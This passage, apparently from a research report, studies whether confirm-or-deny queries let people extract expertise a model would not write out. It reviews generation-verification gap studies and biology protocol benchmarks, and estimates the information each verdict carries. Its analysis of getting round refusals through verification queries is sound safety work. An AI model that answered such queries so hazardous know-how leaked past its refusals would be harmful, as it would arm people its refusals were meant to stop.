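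But this channel can now carry more than ten bits, because the questions also contain information. Suppose an expert asks the baker, "Did the first rise last about ninety minutes?" The question alone tells her that the length of the first rise matters and that ninety minutes is a plausible value, and the answer adds at most one more bit.

The compression accounting also depends on which model writes the questions. When Haiku writes them, anyone with a copy of Haiku can regenerate them, so only the ten replies need to be sent. When Opus writes them, the text has to be sent too. At the paper's upper figure of about 17 bits per token (a word or part of a word), ten questions of twenty tokens each could add more than 3,000 bits.

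This arm can't separate the value of knowing what to ask from the value of reading an expert's questions, since Haiku got both. It does show that a model restricted to "yes" and "no" would also have to avoid asking leading questions. Chat models often ask users for clarification, and a question like "did you adjust the time for a cold kitchen?" gives the user a hint.

*Socratic Students* (2025) lets the stronger model say much more than yes or no. A student model asks this teacher five questions, and the teacher replies with a written clarification, under instructions not to reveal the final answer. The teacher can follow that rule and still explain every step the student is missing, so the rule is much less restrictive than a one-word limit.

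### Hearing only that an answer is wrong

A model can also judge only the finished answer, as when the baker shows someone her whole recipe and asks if it is right. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested this with five older models on 709 four-option mathematics questions. After a model chose an option, the researchers told it whether its choice was correct and let it answer again.

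A solver that crossed out the rejected option and guessed among the other three would be right 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its errors and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, while GPT-4o matched the guessing rate. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only about 17%, so being told truthfully that an answer was wrong helped them less than it would have helped someone who knew no mathematics but could cross out an option. These two models must often have repeated the rejected option or been biased toward another wrong one.

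The models made better use of "yes" than of "no". After hearing that an answer was correct, they kept it at least 97% of the time, and Tao and colleagues attribute much of the overall improvement to this. Rinberg and colleagues found a similar effect when they ran their protocol on geometry problems that Haiku had already solved. Haiku ended up with a wrong answer on 17.3% of them when it answered its own questions and on 11.3% when Opus answered. Confirmation can stop an asker from spoiling correct work, even though it adds nothing to the procedure.

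### Hearing where the error is

Someone who learns which step is wrong knows where to look. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, studied how much this helps, using 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by PaLM 2, a Google model. The problems were simple, such as sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, and matching brackets. Annotators or a program marked the first mistake in each solution.

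The models of 2023 were poor at finding these mistakes. GPT-4 did best, and it located the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, 53% of the time. To test correction separately, the researchers used the marked location to restart the solution:

1. They kept every step before the first mistake.
2. They had PaLM 2 write the faulty step again, with some randomness, until it produced something different or had tried eight times.
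3. PaLM 2 then completed the solution from there.

They compared this with restarting from a randomly chosen step, which also gives the model another try. Restarting at the true location of the mistake fixed an average of 28% of the wrong answers across the five tasks, against 14% for a random location. The advantage was largest in percentage points on following swapped objects (44% against 20%) and largest as a ratio on bracket matching (18% against 5%), where the solutions averaged more than 24 steps and a random restart would rarely hit the right one. In simulations, locating the mistake correctly 60% to 70% of the time was enough for the restarts to correct more answers than they spoiled on most tasks.

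Later work suggests a limit to this benefit. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) call the 2023 correction result "perhaps unsurprising", because continuing from a correct beginning takes only the abilities that the model used in the first place. PaLM 2 could already sort words and had made a slip, so it needed only to be told which step was wrong.

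Samanta and colleagues asked whether a model can find its own faulty step once a perfect checker has told it that its final answer is wrong. They tested eight open-weight models on mathematics, science and commonsense questions. Each model wrote its reasoning as separate steps. When the checker rejected its answer, the model named the first faulty step and restarted from there, until the checker accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. This produced gains of 15% to 31%.

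Restarts from before the first error succeeded 2.7 times as often as restarts that left the error in place. That ratio probably overstates the value of knowing where the error is, since problems where a model can't find its mistake are likely to be ones it can't solve. The error locations are also uncertain, because the researchers took them from the judgements of three Claude models, which all agreed 68% of the time.

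When a model lacks the skill for a step, pointing to it helps much less. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a small classifier used a model's internal activity to flag 178 real arithmetic errors. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected at most 11.8% of them, or about 21.

Locating a mistake also takes more than knowing the right answer. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to identify the first wrong step in a student's solution even when they could see a correct one. This may help explain how Opus could answer questions about individual steps wrongly, whichever reference it had. These results are from mathematics and don't show how accurately models find wrong steps in biology.

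### Many attempts and a reliable checker

Instead of repairing a single attempt, the asker could make many attempts and let a checker pick out a correct one. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this can help a weak model. The most striking result was on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults in which automatic tests show whether a repair works. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, it produced at least one repair that passed the tests for 56% of the faults. The best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%.

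The tests supplied no programming knowledge, only a "yes" or "no" on each complete candidate. This was the least efficient kind of question in the baker's case, and the model made up for the inefficiency by trying many candidates.

A second experiment shows what happens when the checker is missing. Brown and colleagues had the small model Llama-3-8B attempt 128 competition problems in mathematics up to 10,000 times each. It reached the correct answer at least once on 82.9% of them within 100 attempts and on 98.4% within 10,000. But someone still had to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones. The researchers tried choosing the most common answer, and using a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. At 10,000 attempts, then, a perfect checker would have been worth 57 percentage points. (It would also have accepted lucky guesses,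 because it looked only at the final answer.)

A checker can't help if the model never produces a right answer. In the same study, models from the small Pythia family solved none of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) tested a compressed version of a model with 27 billion parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The compressed version used about one bit of storage per parameter. On four programming benchmarks, its single-attempt accuracy was 2 to 8 points lower than the original's. With only two to four attempts and some tests for choosing among them, it matched or beat the original's single attempt on all four.

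Compression had made the model less reliable but had removed little of its ability. The share of problems solved at least once in 50 attempts differed by at most 1.5 percentage points between the two versions. The checker only had to pick out the compressed model's correct attempts.

Galanti and colleagues also replaced the supplied tests with tests that a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model wrote for itself. With 50 attempts on the BigCodeBench benchmark, the model's accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 67.9% with the supplied tests. Many right and wrong programs produced identical results on the model's own tests, so no way of counting those results could separate them. On another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the main obstacle was that 57% of the tasks had no correct solution among 500 attempts.

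### What carries over to hazardous expertise

None of these studies involved restricted knowledge, and the askers were all models. In any field, though, an accurate "yes" or "no" should still help people who can propose the right answer at least occasionally, because that finding follows from what a checker does. An experienced practitioner who makes occasional mistakes is roughly like the compressed model and might need only a few checks, while a beginner with no workable idea is closer to Pythia.

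Haiku could ask only about its own ideas, but a person can collect candidates from elsewhere as easily as the baker finds recipes. If one of them is right, she is like someone with thousands of attempts at a mathematics problem who can't recognise the correct one. A reliable checker would then help her far more than Opus helped Haiku. The small gain in the ten-question experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a checker would give little help to someone with a good library.

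It is also uncertain how well mathematics stands in for technical expertise. A mathematics problem usually contains everything a capable solver needs, so rechecking the work can be enough, but it can't supply a fact the solver never knew, such as how long a dough takes to rise. Humanity's Last Exam probably comes closest to testing missing knowledge, and Opus's answers raised recovery on it by only 1.4 points. It was also one of the sets on which Opus's questions helped most, as you would expect if the asker didn't know what to ask about.

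The checkers differ even more. Programmers can run tests in seconds, and the researchers already had the answers to the mathematics problems. A laboratory procedure rarely has such a quick test, so a language model's opinion is more valuable there. But even a stronger model can be wrong, as Opus was on a shopping bill and a counting problem, and the experiments with perfect checkers don't measure how often this happens.

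In all of these experiments, the task ended with a correct answer. A program that passes its tests is finished, but someone with a correct laboratory procedure still has to carry it out, and a failed attempt doesn't show whether the instructions or the person's technique was at fault. A yes/no check of the written procedure could help identify which was at fault, so that the person doesn't keep changing correct instructions.

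## Why models recognise facts they cannot produce

In the experiments between models, the judge was a stronger model or a perfect checker. Developers more often have to worry about a single model that can check expertise it fails or refuses to write out. The gap between what such a model can recognise and what it can produce depends partly on the kind of knowledge.

### Facts, searches and matters of taste

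Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of generation-verification gap: factual, computational and aesthetic.

A factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. Davidson and colleagues think it is wider in language models because of how they generate text. A model only has to choose between "true" and "false" to verify a fact, but to produce one it has to pick word after word from its whole vocabulary, and one bad choice can spoil the answer.

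A computational gap arises when finding a solution takes a long search but checking one does not, as with the satisfiability problem. An aesthetic gap lets people recognise great prose they could never write. Language models can similarly prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it.

The paper doesn't discuss practical expertise, which includes all three kinds. In baking, the rising time and oven temperature are facts. Scheduling six doughs so each is ready when the only oven is free is a computational problem, because a finished timetable is much easier to check than to devise. Judging whether dough feels properly kneaded is closest to the aesthetic kind. A written yes/no exchange probably helps least there, because the baker has to describe the feel of the dough before a model can judge it.

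Factual gaps are the easiest to study, because experimenters can score the answers and control which sentences taught the model each fact.

### Recall and recognition

Psychologists have long distinguished recall, such as remembering a name, from recognition, such as picking the name from a list. Some theories attribute the two to partly separate processes. Most people have had a word on the tip of their tongue and recognised it at once when somebody else said it.

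Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for something similar in 13 language models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before a name or date, and had it supply what came next. They then asked ordinary questions in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it could answer in both directions.

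GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models in the study, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet such models failed to recall about 26% to 34% when they had to answer immediately, and 11% to 12% even when they could reason first. The failures were concentrated in two places:

- **Rare facts.** Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. Of the facts it had stored, it could immediately recall only 63% of the rare ones, against 85% of the popular ones.
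- **Reversed questions.** GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. When the researchers offered a list of possible answers, reversed questions were no harder for most models.

Much specialist knowledge is rare in the same sense, so asking a model to choose among candidate answers might reveal facts that an open question misses. However, models are relatively likely to have stored facts from Wikipedia, and they can sometimes pick the right option by eliminating the others.

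In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared how well three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters recognise facts and how well they produce them. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle, and added the correct answer if it wasn't among them. They then ranked the answers by how likely the model was to write each one, and again by how likely it was to say "true" when asked if the answer was correct. The second ranking separated right answers from wrong ones better for every model and every type of question.

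A classifier that read the model's internal activity did even better. On 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not written that answer in 1,000 attempts. An ordinary user can't read that activity, so this result concerns what a model stores rather than what a user could get from it.

In one example, the researchers asked Gemma 2 who produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The model had almost no chance of writing "Volvo Buses", but when the researchers proposed that answer, it gave a 98% probability that the answer was true. It gave the same probability to "BMW Group", so someone who checked both answers would have got a "yes" to each.

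### Teaching models invented facts

Outsiders cannot tell how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts. In one, the imaginary drug Hoibalbali cures the imaginary disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten sentences expressing each fact and trained eight open models on them: a smaller model (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

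The researchers tested the models on questions they had not seen in training. The models had to name the cure, accept Hoibalbali as the cure, and reject a false alternative. To control for a tendency to agree, the researchers asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect. They also checked that the models hadn't started saying that Hoibalbali cures malaria.

**Learning the facts.** Verification improved before generation in all eight models. For a time, a model could judge answers well above chance but produce almost none of them. More training usually closed the gap, though it persisted throughout in the smaller Phi-4 model. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two abilities need different amounts of exposure. This makes sense if recognition needs only a weak link between the drug and the disease, while production needs that link to be stronger than the link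 to any other possible answer. The training loss, which developers use to track a model's progress, fell steadily and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

The researchers next trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed. Their accuracy at verifying those facts declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher level, especially in the larger models and in those that had trained longer on the facts. A developer who has tried to remove hazardous knowledge from a model therefore needs to test recognition as well as production.

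**Replacing an answer.** Finally, they rewrote the original sentences with a new answer and continued training. The models began producing the new answer, but when asked, they confirmed both the new and old answers. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It arises because the new sentences didn't mark the old answer as wrong, and real corrections often don't either. A model trained on two editions of a baking manual with different rising times might write out only the newer time but still confirm the older one.

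Each fact in this study was a single statement in a short, clear sentence. A practical method usually requires several facts at once and is spread over many documents, so the order of events may generalise better than the size of the gap.

### Basketball scores and a dispute

Davidson and colleagues tested whether commercial models show the same pattern, using three kinds of real event from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, professional basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. The web covers the stock index heavily and lottery numbers hardly at all. For poorly covered events, models could neither produce nor verify the answer. With more coverage they could verify it but not produce it, and with more still they could do both. Models could do both for stock values from earlier years than for basketball scores, and never fully managed both for lottery numbers.

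Basketball games from around 2013 fall in the middle. The paper imagines Alice and Bob disagreeing about one of these games, with Alice right. GPT-5.4 accepted 80% of true scores from that time and rejected 88% of false ones, so if it judges each score separately and its errors are independent, there are four possible outcomes:

- It accepts Alice's score and rejects Bob's: 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4%.
- It rejects Alice's and accepts Bob's: 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4%.
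- It accepts both: 0.80 × 0.12 = 9.6%.
- It rejects both: 0.20 × 0.88 = 17.6%.

The model settles the argument 73% of the time, and in 97% of those cases it picks Alice's score. Davidson and colleagues compare this with the "coin flip" of asking for the score directly. That comparison slightly understates how useful the direct question is, since a wrong score from the model would seldom match Bob's. But given the two proposed scores, the model can still help with many games whose scores it can't produce.

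All this depends on Alice or Bob being right. If both were wrong, the same model would accept exactly one of their scores 21% of the time, and they would think that false score had been confirmed.

Asking a second model catches fewer errors when both models tend to make the same mistakes. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score in 17% of cases, more than twice the rate expected if their errors were unrelated.

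Traces of the multi-verse state also appeared in questions about the weekly American song charts. Models rejected a song less reliably if it had held the same position the week before or after than if it was another song from that week's top ten. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because neighbouring weeks are easy to confuse anyway.

### The habit of saying yes

Several models accepted true statements more readily than they rejected false ones, which Davidson and colleagues call an affirmation bias. The first two columns of figures below are their averages over stocks, basketball and the lottery. The last two are calculated from the first two, assuming half of the candidates are true.

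| Model and reasoning effort | Accepts true answers | Rejects false answers | A "yes" is right | A "no" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 82% | 83% | 83% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4, low | 82% | 64% | 69% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 90% | 61% | 70% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, low | 71% | 54% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, medium | 91% | 43% | 61% | 83% |

At low effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 accepted true answers equally often. A "yes" from GPT-5.4 was less reliable because the model also accepted 36% of false answers, compared with 17% for Gemini. Only a tenth of the beginner's recipes were right, so at these rates a "yes" would be correct 35% of the time from Gemini and 20% of the time from GPT-5.4.

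Extra reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models say "yes" more often to both true and false answers. A "yes" was about as reliable as before, but a "no" became rarer and more reliable. A model that often says "yes" can therefore still help someone rule out wrong answers, even if its "yes" is weak evidence that an answer is right.

More reasoning did not help these models produce answers either, whereas Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models could not recall immediately. However, Davidson and colleagues raised reasoning effort from low to medium, while Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with none. Low effort may already have provided most of the benefit, and reasoning may help less with recalling a basketball score than a band's first venue.

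The models also differed in when they declined to answer. When asked to produce answers, GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model tested, got almost none right and declined most of the harder questions. No model ever declined to verify an answer. Nano's verdicts were right only 39% of the time on average, so they gave the asker unfounded confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro also declined many lottery questions but would judge any set of numbers it was given. One published response accepted a set of winning numbers on the grounds that statements in such prompts are often accurate. Another suggested that the numbers were probably made up to test the model.

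The results suggest that a model that tends to decline one form of a question may still answer the other. However, the models tested declined because they didn't know the answer, not because it was dangerous, and a developer can train a model to refuse both forms of a hazardous question.

### Learning to judge without learning to produce

A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Checking a proposed route is much easier than finding one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, to prefer valid routes to invalid ones. On networks it hadn't seen, the model ranked the valid route higher in 99.3% of pairs, but it could not produce a single valid route, even for the networks in its training data.

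This is possible because the researchers scored a route by comparing the model's probability of writing it after training with the probability before. Suppose the probability starts at one in a trillion for both a valid route and an invalid one, and training raises it to twenty in a trillion for the valid route only. The score then clearly separates the two routes, but the model would still almost never write the valid one. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can judge perfectly by this score while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by no more than a fixed factor, so a chance that was negligible before training can stay negligible.

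The test was easier than an ordinary yes/no question, since guessing would have ranked half the pairs correctly. Users of a chat model also can't usually see these probabilities. The experiment shows that a model can have one of the two abilities with almost none of the other, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a deployed system.

Training a model to judge mathematical solutions can also make it better at producing them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models, rewarding one for solving problems and the other only for judging whether its own solutions were right. The versions trained to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve: 21.7% against 20.2% for the smallest model, 29.5% against 28.5% for the middle one and 38.4% against 38.9% for the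 largest.

Training models to solve problems improved their judgement much less reliably than training them to judge improved their problem-solving. When the smallest model judged another model's solutions, training it to solve problems left its accuracy at 46%, while training it to judge raised this to 62%. For the largest model, though, training to solve improved judgement nearly as much as training to judge did.

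These results are compatible with the Hamiltonian experiment. Chen and colleagues discarded any problem on which all of a model's attempts failed, so their models practised judging solutions to problems they could already sometimes solve. Checking a mathematical solution also means redoing some of the reasoning, which gives practice at solving that confirming a rising time does not. A developer who trains a model to check technical work would have to test whether the model had also become better at producing it.

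### Where the gap disappears or reverses

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Mind the Gap* that models gained almost nothing on factual questions by checking their own answers. They had Qwen-2 models of several sizes write 128 answers to each question, rate them and keep the best. This raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, even for the largest model, which got 41% right without this step. Song and colleagues reason that a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't, so verification adds little.

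Davidson and colleagues suggest that the facts appeared often enough in these models' training data for the gap to close. This could explain the models' correct answers, but not the 59% of questions that the largest model got wrong, unless those facts hardly appeared in its training data.

The results of Gekhman and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a model can't select a correct answer it never writes. When their classifier chose among the models' own answers, it was right 23.7% of the time. Adding the correct answer to lists that lacked it raised this to 32.0%. An asker who brings a candidate answer from a library does the same thing, so a test of self-improvement can miss knowledge that a confirm-or-deny query would reveal. The classifier also often passed over correct answers that were already on the original lists, since a perfect judge would have scored 44.3% on them.

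A particular model can fail to check answers even when the task is easy to check in principle. Song and colleagues also tested models on four-by-four sudoku puzzles. Filtering its own answers raised the largest Qwen-2 model's score from 9% to 26%, but the smaller ones gained nothing. In mathematics, they found that stronger models were better judges, but that any judge helped less when a stronger model had written the answers, because the remaining mistakes were harder to spot. A skilled baker who brings a model better candidate answers may therefore get less reliable verdicts on them.

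The form of a question also affects how easily a model recognises the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared three tasks built from the same questions: writing an answer, choosing from a full list, and judging each option separately. Choosing was much easier than the other two, and judging the options separately was nearly as hard as writing an answer. This was partly because one wrong verdict failed the whole question. A model that judged each of ten options with 95% accuracy would get all ten right only about 60% of the time, if its errors were independent. Still, a baker who asks a model to choose among four rising times gives it an easier task than one who asks whether a single time is right, because the model can compare the times and rely on one being correct.

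Chandak and colleagues also explain how producing an answer can be easier than judging one. If a question has many correct answers, a model needs to produce only one, but a judge has to assess whichever one it is given. A model might give the same reliable bread recipe every time and still misjudge an unfamiliar recipe, with a long cold rise, that works just as well.

Something like this may explain the results of *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known evidence of a reversed gap. The study compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language tasks, such as continuing a conversation or summarising an article. On ten of them, at least one of the models beat people at writing a response but did worse than people at choosing the right one from a list. GPT-4 picked the correct summary of an article every time when the wrong options were off topic, but only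 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

The paradox is that a model judges worse than a person who writes equally well, which can be true even if the model judges better than it writes. The models are old, and Davidson and colleagues reasonably treat these tasks as different from recalling facts. But a procedure is like a summary in that several versions can be acceptable and a bad one may differ from them only in a detail.

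Studies of self-correction also find that models judge their own work poorly. *SAFE* (2026), which proposes a separate verifier for multi-step answers, cites earlier evidence that models struggle to repair their own reasoning without outside information. These failures may overstate how badly a model would judge someone else's procedure, because a model that checks its own work is judging an answer it was already inclined to give.

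## How well models find the wrong step in a laboratory procedure

Facts and mathematics problems test technical expertise imperfectly, because much of that expertise is knowing how to carry out a procedure. Several groups have tested models more directly on laboratory protocols, the written step-by-step instructions for an experiment. The protocols were harmless and came mostly from everyday biology.

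### How the tests work

Someone could turn the bread recipe into a test item like this:

1. Start with a recipe that works, in which the dough rises for ninety minutes.
2. Change one detail so that the recipe fails, such as shortening the rise to ten minutes.
3. Describe what goes wrong, such as a dense, flat loaf.
4. Ask the model about the mistake, and compare its answer with the change.

The second stage needs care because not every change to a procedure spoils the result. Baking bread for 34 minutes instead of 35 makes no real difference, and letting the dough rise overnight in the fridge departs from the recipe but works well. For *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) therefore told the experts writing their questions to choose errors that would unambiguously spoil the result.

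The fourth stage can take several forms:

- Judging the whole protocol: "Does this recipe contain a mistake?"
- Judging one step: "Is step 3 correct?"
- Naming the faulty step: "Which step is wrong?"
- Repairing the protocol: "What should the baker change?"

Only the first three are confirm-or-deny queries, but most of the well-known tests ask for a repair. They also tend to tell the model that a mistake exists and to describe the failed result, which narrows the search. Such tests can't measure a model's false alarm rate, which is how often it calls a correct step or procedure faulty. Somebody with an untried procedure has no failed result to describe and doesn't know whether the procedure contains a mistake.

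### Published protocols with planted errors

ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of biology tests. Its questions present common published protocols with serious errors added, describe the result and ask how to fix the procedure. In the original version, the model picks the fix from a list or declines to answer, much as the baker asks which of four rising times is best.

Scores on this version have risen quickly. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists results on the version's 108 public questions. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, got 53% right, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, got 83%. The human comparison group got 79%.

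The questions are much harder without a list of answers to choose from. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's newer GPT-6 models scored between 35% and 44% on 108 ProtocolQA questions that OpenAI had converted to short written answers. Nineteen scientists with PhDs also took this version, and the one at the 80th percentile scored 54%.

The gap of about 40 points is only a rough guide, because the results come from different models and different ways of marking. People also did worse without the options, which suggests that the cause isn't peculiar to language models. Chandak and colleagues found the same advantage in choosing from a list. An asker who already has a shortlist of possible fixes gives the model that advantage.

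LABBench2, released in April 2026 as the successor to LAB-Bench, has 125 protocol questions. Its protocols are longer and more complex than LAB-Bench's, and some are unpublished. Some questions require the model to find the error in a full document, such as a PDF. Models are instructed to identify a single important error, because they otherwise tend to suggest several changes.

Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and type of task. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to written answers replacing multiple choice and to more realistic settings, in which models must find the right source or work from files. They also wrote many new questions, and because all these changes came at once, the drop doesn't show how much each contributed. The range also covers tasks such as reading scientific figures and handling DNA sequences, so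 it may not apply to protocol questions.

BioLP-bench (Ivanov, 2024) comes closer to testing whether a model can find the wrong step. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) explain in *BenchBench-Protocol* that each BioLP-bench protocol contains one serious mistake, and the model has to identify the step that contains it. BioProBench (2025) covers more kinds of task, including recognising errors, correcting them, ordering steps and writing protocols. A model could do well on the ordering task by noticing that one step uses something made in another, without knowing whether either step's temperature or timing is right.

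### Protocols that models have not read

A model might spot a changed number in a famous protocol because it remembers the original. To avoid this, OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from 52 protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and are not available online. Scientists who had adapted a protocol from a publication had to change several of its steps significantly. The scientists then wrote three questions about each protocol, each describing a realistic error, such as poor technique in breaking up a sample, and the failure it caused. Twelve other experts answered the questions to provide a human comparison.

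| Test | Expert at 80th percentile (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Luna (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54 | 41.4 | 44.4 | 34.9 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 48.4 | 45.3 | 38.6 |

Astra, the most capable of the three, refused some questions. Counting its refusals as correct answers raises its scores to 45.4% and 63.5%, which OpenAI treats as upper limits on what the model could do. The 15-point rise on TroubleshootingBench means that Astra declined about 15% of those questions.

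All three models beat the expert benchmark on the unpublished protocols but fell short of it on the published ones. If they relied mainly on remembering protocols, you would expect the opposite. One possible explanation is that ProtocolQA's questions were originally multiple choice. Without the options, a question may have several sensible answers, but the marking credits only one. The two groups of experts were also small, so the difference between their scores may be a poor guide to which test is harder.

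OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation, the point where a test no longer separates strong models, and is considering retiring it. But more than half of Astra's answers didn't earn credit, even if some of those were refusals. A model can outperform most experts on a test like this and still often fail to explain what went wrong.

### Testing sound protocols as well as faulty ones

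*BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, October 2026) contains the closest test to the baker's "is this right?" Its test set has 2,649 protocols with 11,701 steps. There are 1,345 sound protocols and 1,304 with at least one error, so a model can't do well by calling everything faulty. Each protocol comes with the purpose of the experiment but no description of a failed result. Models had to judge the whole protocol and, separately, each step, answering only "1" for correct or "0" for an error.

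The researchers also trained a checker called BioPRM. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, already trained to write protocols. They then trained it on about 22,000 sound and faulty protocols, labeled with the wrong steps and the type of error. The table compares BioPRM with general-purpose models.

| Checker | Faulty protocols caught | Sound protocols wrongly flagged | Faulty steps caught | Sound steps wrongly flagged |
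|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 75% | 43% | 57% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 50% | 56% | 11% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73% | 35% | 59% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-flash | 49% | 16% | 42% | 14% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 45% | 12% | 39% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 51% | 10% | 51% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without the training | 9% | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| BioPRM | 80% | 9% | 70% | 2% |

GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 caught about three-quarters of the faulty protocols, but they also flagged about half of the sound ones. They found fault too readily, whereas on facts such as basketball scores, models tended to say "yes" too readily. DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen raised fewer false alarms but missed about half of the faulty protocols.

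Accuracy alone would hide these differences. Only about 11% of the steps are wrong, so a checker that approved every step would be 88.5% accurate, slightly above GPT-6 Luna's 88.3%. F1 is a more useful measure, which combines the share of faulty steps that a checker catches with the share of the steps it flags that are faulty. BioPRM caught 70.3% of faulty steps, and 84.9% of the steps it flagged were faulty, for an F1 of 76.9%. GPT-6 Luna's F1 was 47.8%, since only 41% of the steps it flagged were faulty. Qwen had the best F1 of the general models, at 57.7%.

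BioPRM found some kinds of error more easily than others. Its F1 score was 85% for wrong actions, 72% for wrong materials and 66% for wrong settings, such as temperatures or times. The score was lowest, at 60%, when a step depended on something that earlier steps hadn't provided, as in a recipe that calls for risen dough but has no step for letting it rise. BioPRM could find these errors only by comparing steps, and it caught 49% of them.

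### How many bits a verdict carries

These error rates can be used to estimate how much information a one-word verdict gives the asker. The two kinds of mistake are not equally common here, so the calculation has to treat them separately instead of using the simple formula for a noisy answer, which assumes equal rates. It starts with the entropy of the verdict, which measures how uncertain an outsider would be about the verdict. It then subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the outsider knew whether the protocol was faulty, because that part reflects only the checker's inconsistency.

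Shao and colleagues report testing every model on the same set of protocols. BioPRM's rates fit the full set, but GPT-6 Luna's published recall, precision and false alarm rate can't all be right for that set's mix of faulty and correct protocols. They fit a sample of 265, of which 113 were faulty. The rates for the other five general models that the researchers reached through online services fit samples of 192 to 265 protocols.

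| Stage of the calculation | GPT-6 Luna | BioPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty protocols flagged | 85 of 113 (75.2%) | 1,038 of 1,304 (79.6%) |
| Sound protocols flagged | 65 of 152 (42.8%) | 126 of 1,345 (9.4%) |
| All protocols flagged | 150 of 265 (56.6%) | 1,164 of 2,649 (43.9%) |
| Entropy of the verdict | 0.987 bit | 0.989 bit |
| Entropy if the protocol is faulty | 0.808 bit | 0.730 bit |
| Entropy if the protocol is sound | 0.985 bit | 0.449 bit |
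| Average of the last two, weighted by number of protocols | 0.909 bit | 0.587 bit |
| Information in the verdict | 0.078 bit | 0.402 bit |

A verdict from GPT-6 Luna therefore provided about 0.08 bit of information and one from BioPRM about 0.40 bit, compared with almost exactly one bit from a perfect checker. Even if GPT-6 Luna's errors were independent, it would take at least 13 of its verdicts to provide one bit. With only 265 protocols, sampling error alone means that GPT-6 Luna's true figure could be between roughly 0.03 and 0.15 bit.

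The same calculation, assuming equal numbers of sound and faulty protocols, gives 0.05 bit for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.16 bit for Qwen3.8-flash-next, the best of the general models. It gives less than 0.01 bit for the untrained Llama model. Specialised training turned a model from the same family into the best checker in the study, so a checker's usefulness doesn't depend only on general ability.

By these figures, if half of the procedures people check are sound, approval from GPT-6 Luna raises the chance that a given one is sound from 50% to 70%, and approval from BioPRM raises it to 82%. Approval is less reliable for a beginner, whose procedures are more often wrong. If ten of her hundred procedures were sound, GPT-6 Luna would approve about six of the sound ones and 22 of the wrong ones, so its approval would be correct about 20% of the time. BioPRM would approve nine sound ones and 18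 wrong ones, so its approval would be correct about a third of the time.

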